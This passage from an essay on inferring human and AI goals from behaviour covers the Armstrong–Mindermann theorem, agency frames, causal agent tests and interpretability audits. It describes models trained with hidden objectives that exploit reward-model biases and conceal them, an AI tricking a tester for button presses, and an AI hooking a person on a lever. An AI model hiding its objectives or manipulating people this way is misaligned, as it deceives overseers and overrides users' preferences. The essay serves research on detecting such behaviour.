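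Both results assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as flipping a sign are short. Someone could design a language that gives the sensible pair the shortest description, but only if they already knew which pair was sensible. The results also hold for complexity measures that count running time, though the greedy and anti-greedy pairs require an extra assumption. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help, because each degenerate pair has one trivially simple component.

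This proof does not show that Occam's razor picks the wrong pair, because the sensible pair might be just as simple as the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann believe that it is considerably more complex, but they state this as a conjecture and call their arguments for it mostly qualitative. First, a sensible pair has to contain a great deal of detail about bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include the strength of this effect in every case. Second, judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person depending on the order of the questions, so choosing a sensible pair seems to require information that is not in the policy. They add that people have looked for a simple theory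 of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

### Kokotajlo's objection

The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo challenged this second part in 2019. He asked readers to suppose that the intended pair is the simplest way to generate the policy, since human behaviour does come from people pursuing things with limited brains. The shortest description of the policy would then already contain p and R. The degenerate pairs are built out of the policy, so they would all be slightly longer than the intended pair, and a search for the simplest pair would find the intended one first.

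Kokotajlo did not believe this hypothesis, but he objected that the paper had not ruled it out. Showing that the intended pair is complex is not enough, he argued, because the policy is complex too. Containing more information does not make something more complex either, because every way of generating a policy contains more information than the policy itself. He compared the long failure to find a simple theory to physics, where the search for the laws of nature is also unfinished, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless.

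Armstrong replied that the pairs differ in how much information their biases contain. The person has no bias in the greedy and indifferent pairs, and has the same bias at every step in the anti-greedy pair. But the sensible pair lets us compute a complicated bias function, with a different value in almost every situation. A program for the sensible pair must therefore be at least as long as the shortest program that produces both the policy and the bias function. Armstrong compared this to two compressed files, one that unpacks to a picture and another that unpacks to the same picture plus a second, largely unrelated one. The second file has to be bigger.

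Kokotajlo answered that this begged the question. If his hypothesis is true, the second picture is related to the first, because the shortest description of the policy already contains everything needed to work out the biases. Armstrong accepted that there might be a simple way to get from the policy to the biases, but said that this needed support and that the fact that nobody had found one was evidence against it. The exchange ended with the conjecture neither proved nor refuted.

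Kokotajlo seems right about the logic, but his hypothesis would help less than it appears to. Suppose the intended pair is the simplest, and reversing the signs takes three extra bits. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's weight for each extra bit, so it would favour the intended pair over its opposite by 8 to 1. If one of the two is correct, there is still a one in nine chance that the person wants the reverse of what the AI thinks, and no observation could change these odds. Kokotajlo objected that one could negate any scientific theory twice in the same way, and that this does not discredit Occam's razor elsewhere. But a scientist who uses the doubly negated theory makes the same predictions, so the negations do no harm. An AI that takes R out of the reversed pair and maximises it loses the second minus sign, which cancelled the one in R, and so works against what the person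 wants.

Kokotajlo disagreed with Armstrong's argument more than with his conclusion. He too suspected that Occam's razor is insufficient, but for a different reason. He wrote that the best theory of the brain will probably have many components and no neat division into planner and reward, so people will have to debate which components an AI should serve.

### Normative assumptions

People do work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what someone wants, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that no amount of behavioural data can supply.

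In the lever example, the greedy pair and the addict's pair both fit the same policy. Assuming that people are nearly rational leads to the greedy pair, while assuming that what people say when calm counts for more than what they do beside the lever may lead to the addict's pair. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* describes such normative assumptions as the extra information needed to get from a policy to preferences and biases. Armstrong wants as few of them as possible, and suggests that an AI with a good grasp of human concepts might need little more than a pointer to the right ones. A language model trained on human writing has presumably absorbed many of our judgements about one another, but someone still has to decide that it should defer to them.

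The 2017 paper treats this as an instance of David Hume's claim that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is". *The Specification Trap* (2025) applies Hume's claim to every method that learns values from data, and adds that modelling human values as a utility function is already a normative commitment. The comparison with Hume is a little loose, because what a person wants is normally considered a fact about them. It fits better when an observer calls a choice a mistake.

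### Overriding a person's preferences

An appendix to the paper uses the same model to define manipulation. In the model, a person's policy covers every situation, including those in which someone has drugged or deceived them. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine an AI that can either leave a person alone or replace their behaviour with a policy that perfectly maximises some new reward function. Afterwards, one can say that the person is still rational and now wants something new, or that they want what they always wanted and the AI has taken over their planner. The behaviour again fits both descriptions.

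Given an observer's choice of a pair (p, R), the AI overrides the person's reward function if it puts them in a situation where their policy has high regret according to R. If the tester in Armstrong's button example wants to press the button only for good behaviour, the AI that tricks the tester overrides those preferences. The inspector presumably wants to inspect, so the same trick overrides his preferences too, even though it is not wireheading relative to the researchers' goal.

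The appendix also explains why an AI that maximises expected reward would hook a person on pressing a lever. Suppose the person, left alone, will earn 100 over some period by their real reward function. If the AI hooks them, they will earn 95 by that function but 1,000 by a new one that rewards pressing. If the AI gives even a 1% chance to the theory that the hooked person really wants to press, the expected reward from hooking them is 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 95, or about 104, which is more than the 100 from leaving them alone. Making the AI more careful about probabilities does not remove the problem, because it can look for a new reward function that is very easy to satisfy.

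The definition has no natural zero point, so an AI that merely fails to make someone perfectly rational also counts as overriding their preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their model does not capture mental integrity or self-determination.

### What later research has added

Research from 2025 and 2026 works out what an observer can infer under particular assumptions, without contradicting the theorem. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) accept the result and use extra data, training a model on examples of behaviour paired with known rewards. The model can then predict the rewards behind new behaviour, even behaviour that is very bad at achieving them, if it comes from the same distribution as the training examples. The normative assumption is now in the reward labels. Experimenters know the reward for a robot reaching for an object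 because they set the task, but for a lever presser, somebody would have to decide whether the people in the training data really wanted to stop.

The usual alternative is to assume a model of how people choose, but the wrong model can lead to serious mistakes about what they want. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the standard models are wrong in most applications, although the error in the inferred reward can shrink as the model improves. However, Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof that, where actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model can produce an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward.

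Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider someone who is still finding out what they like. If the observer assumes only that the person's average regret shrinks towards zero, it can learn which action is best by copying the person's latest choice, but it cannot learn how much better that action is. A stronger assumption is that the person chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βR), where β measures how rational they are, and that their estimate of the reward R becomes accurate over time. The observer can then infer the size of the preference from how often the person chooses each action. Someone who settles on pressing 90% of the time values pressing over refraining by about 2.2 if β is 1, and by about 1.1 if β is 2. Both assumptions imply that the person comes to favour the action that is best for them, which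 rules out, before any data are collected, the possibility that they are an addict who wants to stop.

Knowing an agent's goal is not always enough to predict its behaviour, because its choices also depend on its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that has correctly learned the effects of two treatments. It then meets patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure fixed. Two models of the world that the AI might hold fit everything it has done so far. For these patients, the treatments have expected utilities of 0.2 and 0.8 in one model, and 0.8 and 0.4 in the other, so an observer who knows what the AI wants still cannot tell which treatment it will choose.

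Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask whether experiments can reveal what a person wants when observation cannot. They model a user who repeatedly picks among options and learns from the results, but perceives those results with a bias. Suppose the user notices only half of all successes. Options that succeed 80% and 40% of the time then seem to succeed 40% and 20% of the time, and the user makes each choice with the same probability as an unbiased person whose options really do succeed at those lower rates. An observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which of the two they are watching.

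Confirmation bias, in which the user discounts disappointing results, is easier to detect by experiment. If the observer makes an option fail repeatedly, an unbiased user stops choosing it, while a strongly biased one keeps choosing it. In simulations, this test distinguished the two within 16 to 27 rounds, though Biechy and colleagues say that 16 forced failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real users. The test does not work on the user who misses half the successes. Whether observation alone can detect confirmation bias is an open question.

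For the lever, the equivalent experiment would be to disconnect the wire and see whether the person keeps pressing. The result would be useful, and given a short list of possible biases, it might show what the person wants. But the guarantees hold only for the kinds of user that the observer has assumed in advance. The person's response to a disconnected lever is part of their policy, and Armstrong and Mindermann's observer could not work out what the person wanted even from the whole policy.

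## Which part of a system holds its goals

Everitt compared the relativity of wireheading with that of agency, and Armstrong partly agreed, linking to a talk in which he discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett. If being an agent depends partly on how an observer looks at a system, examining the system's parts may not be enough to identify its goals.

### Dennett's stance and Armstrong's

Dennett described several ways of predicting what an object will do. Taking the physical stance means applying the laws of physics to what the object is made of, which works well for planets. Taking the intentional stance means treating the object as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. This works well for AlphaZero, a program that plays Go, because its opponent can assume that it is trying to win and doesn't need to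 follow its arithmetic.

Philosophers disagree about what the success of the intentional stance shows. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) presents the stance as a practical strategy that implies nothing about the object's real nature. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) concludes that the usefulness of ascribing agency to a system is at least good evidence that it really is an intentional agent.

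Armstrong proposed a "preference stance", related to Dennett's intentional stance, in which one sees an object as having preferences without assuming that it is good at satisfying them. He thinks the intentional stance already allows for this, and that the two differ in purpose. People take the intentional stance to predict behaviour, and the preference stance to find out what someone wants in order to provide it. The theorem on planners and reward functions shows that two interpretations can predict behaviour equally well but lead a helper to do opposite things.

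Armstrong concluded that having a preference is an interpretation, not a fact about the world. He argued that it feels like a fact because people instinctively interpret one another in much the same way. A reader had objected that simplicity might still favour interpreting a person as competently pursuing good outcomes rather than as systematically bad at pursuing bad ones. Armstrong answered that the ordinary interpretation is simple for us because we evolved the ability to model other people on ourselves. The same ability once made thunder look like an angry god, although "Thor is angry" is a far more complicated theory than electromagnetism for anyone without that ability.

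This explains why the interpretation comes so easily, but it doesn't show that there is no fact about which interpretation is right. The theorem applies to an observer who knows only the policy. Two programs can have the same policy but different parts, and that difference might favour one interpretation.

### Alice's poker hand and the radio

Armstrong tested this idea with a poker game that Xavier O'Rourke devised. Alice holds four tens in the last round, and only a straight flush can beat her. Bob has played very confidently. Alice can call his bet or fold. She may want to win his money, or she may want to lose so that he will be in a good mood later in the evening.

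| What Alice wants | She thinks Bob's hand is worse | She thinks Bob's hand is better |
|---|---|---|
| To win money | Call | Fold |
| To lose to Bob | Fold | Call |

Folding and calling are each compatible with both goals. Asking Alice may not help, since people have strong reasons to mislead others about poker and romance.

Now suppose that an observer can read her algorithm. It computes

P = a × h₁ + (1 − a) × h₂

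and calls if P is above 0.5. The number h₁ depends on Alice's cards and the cards on the table, h₂ depends on Bob's behaviour, and a sets the weight of each. If P is her estimated chance of winning, this Alice wants to win. An Alice whose program calls when P is *below* 0.5 wants to lose. The first folds if she relies entirely on Bob's confidence, the second folds if she ignores it, and the observer can now tell them apart.

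But this depends on what h₂ means. Suppose h₂ is low and Alice folds. If a low value means that Bob has a strong hand, she is folding to save her money. But if she considers Bob a bluffer, it may mean that his hand is weak, and she is folding to let him win. The programmer labelled h₂ "chance of winning", but the arithmetic would be the same without the label.

Armstrong thinks further structure can narrow the choice. It is much more plausible that h₂ estimates Alice's chances if h₂ is a learning algorithm that corrects itself in the right direction whenever Bob shows his cards. He has argued that when a program's internal symbols are detailed enough and relate well enough to the world, only a few interpretations of them make sense.

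His other case shows why understanding one part thoroughly may not be enough. A system is moving an object into storage, and one of its subroutines has to grip a second object, B. A planning subroutine proposes turning on the radio and then gripping B. The plan works, but the radio doesn't help with the grip, so the planning subroutine seems bad at its job.

Whether the subroutine is working properly depends on the goals of the levels above it. If a higher level is meant to minimise the number of steps, the subroutine adds an unnecessary one. If a higher level has the goal of turning the radio on, the subroutine serves that goal, even though nobody passed it down. As in the example of the tester and the inspector, the verdict changes while the code and behaviour stay the same. Here, however, the goal that decides the verdict is elsewhere in the machine, so someone with the whole program could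 look for it. Armstrong advises inferring each subroutine's job from what called it and what happens to its output, then estimating the goal of the whole system. He accepts that several goals may still fit.

### Three kinds of access

In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes three things an observer might know about an agent:

- **Black-box:** what the agent does in response to every input.
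- **White-box:** the algorithm that produces this behaviour, without labels on its parts.
- **Structured white-box:** the algorithm, along with what each part is or does, such as "beliefs", "preferences" or "action selector".

Many algorithms can produce the same behaviour, and choosing the simplest often works well. Many sets of labels can also fit the same algorithm, but Armstrong thinks simplicity is a bad way to choose between labels. In a diagram where "beliefs" and "preferences" both receive observations and feed the action selector, one could swap the two labels. One could also extend the "action selector" label to cover nearly the whole agent, leaving the other two parts as little more than wires. That division is simpler than a sensible one because nobody has to specify where the parts meet, and it is almost exactly the indifferent planner from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

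Armstrong's remedy is to build more assumptions into the concepts. For example, preferences should change more slowly than beliefs, and a red face and shouting should indicate anger. With enough normative assumptions like these, few sets of labels will fit.

Steven Byrnes asked in the comments what happens if no variable or function in a robot's code corresponds to preferences, and onlookers instead compute them from many parts of the robot using a formula it doesn't contain. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting the robot, but added that they might still turn out to be a "natural" abstraction once people have put some effort into defining them. If preferences work the way Byrnes suggested, a search for the part that holds the goals could fail even with all the code available, and the failure would not show that the robot has no goals.

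Another commenter thought Armstrong was underrating simplicity. After hockey teams change ends for the second period, their play is much easier to describe if one separates what each team wants from how it plays. The commenter argued that an AI would have the same reason as a human to find this separation useful. Armstrong replied that this may be true, but people already have a theory of mind and an AI may not, so researchers need to find out by experiment.

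Armstrong (2020), in an earlier post with the same main title, describes two possible outcomes of such experiments. In the optimistic case, an algorithm needs only a few labelled examples of biases and preferences to make sense of everything people have written about them. In the pessimistic case, the brain uses the same machinery for both, as when the moral preference for purity reuses part of the emotion of disgust. The examples then don't generalise, and a more intelligent algorithm would do no better because the categories themselves are not well separated.

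### Drawing the line around an agent

All these cases assume that the observer already knows where the agent is. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that the agent's location also depends on a choice. They start from the view that an agent must have a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that an observer can check each of these four conditions only after making a further commitment, and they call the four commitments together a reference frame.

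An observer could draw the boundary around a thermostat in several ways. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20 degrees", so we need a principle to separate meaningful goals from empty ones. One observer might count any change in output as adaptation, while another might say a device that always responds the same way to the same input never adapts.

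Abel and colleagues mention Occam's razor as an approach to separating meaningful goals from empty ones, and they cite Armstrong and Mindermann. The citation is slightly odd because Armstrong and Mindermann showed that Occam's razor cannot make this distinction by itself. Their negative result supports the main claim of Abel and colleagues' paper better than it supports the sentence that cites it.

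The clearest technical support comes from Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*. A program that learns to play video games often shrinks the screen image before processing it. Jiang points out that the program behaves identically whether the shrinking is counted as part of the agent or part of the environment. However, this choice changes the standard for judging the program, including the value of the best possible policy.

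A made-up example shows how much a program's regret can depend on where we draw the line between agent and environment. Suppose a faint mark appears on 60% of screens. Pressing left earns 1 when the mark is there, and pressing right earns 1 when it is not, but shrinking the picture erases the mark before the program can use it. The program always presses left and earns 0.6 on average. If the shrinking is part of the environment, no policy can use the mark, so 0.6 is the best possible average and the program's regret is 0. If the shrinking is part of the agent, the best policy uses the mark and earns 1 every time, so the same program's regret is 0.4.

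Armstrong's post doesn't discuss boundaries, but his button AI can illustrate how they affect what counts as wireheading. Suppose that a counter records each press as reward, and that the AI rewrites the counter. The AI has modified itself if the system includes the counter, but if the system is only the software, the AI has changed its environment to increase a number. Because avturchin's definition of wireheading required self-modification, it covers the rewriting only when the counter is part of the system. Armstrong's verdict is the same in both cases, because the researchers wanted good behaviour and didn't get it.

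The boundary matters much more to mechanical definitions than to a definition that starts from what people want. It could still matter to Armstrong's later definition, because someone has to decide how much of the world counts as part of a narrow measurement channel.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than their argument requires. An engineer who wants to know whether a thermostat will keep a house warm has a good reason to choose one frame over another, and Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a principle for choosing. They grant that they have neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof.

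### A causal test for goals

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) offers an experimental way to identify agents and their goals. It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese has a 90% chance of being on the right. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left with probability 0.30. If the experimenters move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it chooses left instead.

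The mouse would also respond to a change in how slippery the floor is, so a response alone doesn't show what it wants. The experimenters therefore cut the link between the mouse's position and the cheese. The mouse then has no reason to care how slippery the floor is, which shows that its position was only a means to the cheese. In the model, getting the cheese doesn't lead to anything further, so the algorithm identifies it as the goal.

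This is an advance on watching behaviour because it separates ends from means by experiment. But the result depends on which variables the experimenters include in their model. If their model of the button AI stopped at the press, they would identify the press as the goal. If it also included the reward counter, they would test whether the AI still seeks presses that never reach the counter. If it doesn't, they would classify the press as a means and the counter as the goal. A forum post on the research, also called *Discovering Agents*, makes the general point that the notions of decision and utility make sense only relative to the chosen variables.

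The test can also place goals outside the device being inspected. If a heater began to cool the room, an existing thermostat would not adapt, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only together with the process that created it. They say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, where the agent is the training process because the finished policy is frozen.

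Another example divides the goal between two parts. An "actor" chooses actions to get a high score from a "critic", which aims to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring. Neither has high reward as its objective, but together they pursue it. Paul Christiano had pointed out that a reasonable-looking diagram with the critic as the only agent would imply that the system is not trying to influence the reward. The causal algorithm avoids this mistake by finding two agents. A commenter who worked through a textbook version still preferred to model it as one agent, with the critic as part of how the actor decides.

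### Reading goals from a model's internals

The practical objection is that engineers need to know what a system is likely to do, which doesn't require a unique interpretation. The system's internal structure may narrow the possibilities enough. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for this.

Researchers gave a language model programming tasks with two to four listed steps and examined it just before it began a step. They could read the next step from the output of 122 attention heads, the components that carry information between different places in the text. Descriptions obtained from these heads three tokens (fragments of text) before the model started to write the step were right more than 90% of the time. When the researchers transplanted the heads' output into a program in another language, the model usually carried out the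 same step there, in different code. In another experiment, they changed what a wider set of 250 heads read from the task description, and the model switched to the substituted step about 94% of the time.

This is much firmer than a guess from behaviour, and it is hard to dismiss as only an observer's interpretation. Yet Sen Sharma and colleagues say that whether the model has a goal depends on one's account of goals. The model repeatedly rereads the instructions, compares them with the code so far, and works out what remains. It does not seem to hold a single representation of the step until the step is finished. Some philosophers and psychologists would not count this as having a goal, because they require a goal to be one state that persists, but others allow an agent to retrieve a goal whenever it needs it. The goal's location is also open to interpretation, because its lasting record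 is in the prompt, which an observer can treat as part of the agent or as outside it.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a real counterpart to the radio in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Their agent had to reach a square on a grid. When the grid contained a key but no door, the agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards the key. The researchers treat the key as a distraction, which is sensible given the task they set, but the same moves would not count as wasted if we assumed that the agent also slightly valued keys. They could decode a rough map and some planned moves from the agent's internal activity, but they chose in advance which square counted as the goal.

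Auditors face a harder problem, since they don't know what goal they are looking for. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes an experiment in which Samuel Marks and others trained a language model to have a hidden objective. The model exploited known biases in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and had learned not to reveal this. Other teams then investigated it without knowing the objective. Several found it, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to the data failed. The successful teams found the goal largely by examining the process that created the model, as Kenton and colleagues would have advised.

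Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an attempt to find a model's hidden motivation by reading its internal states. One copy of the model turns an internal state into English, another copy tries to rebuild the state from the English, and training rewards them when the rebuilt state is close to the original. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 whose hidden motivation produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An auditor with this tool but no access to the model's training data identified the motivation 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% without the tool.

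Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can pick out an internal state without being right about what the state does. In one of Anthropic's tests, researchers changed a description from "even numbers are rewarded" to "penalized", and the model's answers changed too, which shows that the state affects the answers. But the state might be a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions, or a disposition to give certain outputs, since all of these would respond to the change in the same way. Alice's h₂ presents the same difficulty.

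Other audits give mixed evidence on how much examining a model's internals helps. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers planted objectives such as promoting a fictional brand of mousse. An internal feature corresponding to the planted objective ranked first in all six paired runs. However, the researchers ranked features by comparing text that displayed the objective with text that did not, so they already knew where the objective would show up.

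*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested a broader set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour. An AI investigator that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. Its best tool, which generated many varied passages for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0% without examining the model's internal activity. Tools that examined or altered internal activity helped with some models. For one group that had learned its behaviour from written descriptions, they raised success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from demonstrations.

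The objection from practice is therefore partly right, because people can sometimes find an objective inside a model without solving Byrnes's problem or agreeing on a definition of agency. But in each of these audits, researchers had planted the objective or behaviour themselves, so they could check the auditor's answer. Šekrst and Geld point out that there is no known answer to check against when the model is one in ordinary use.
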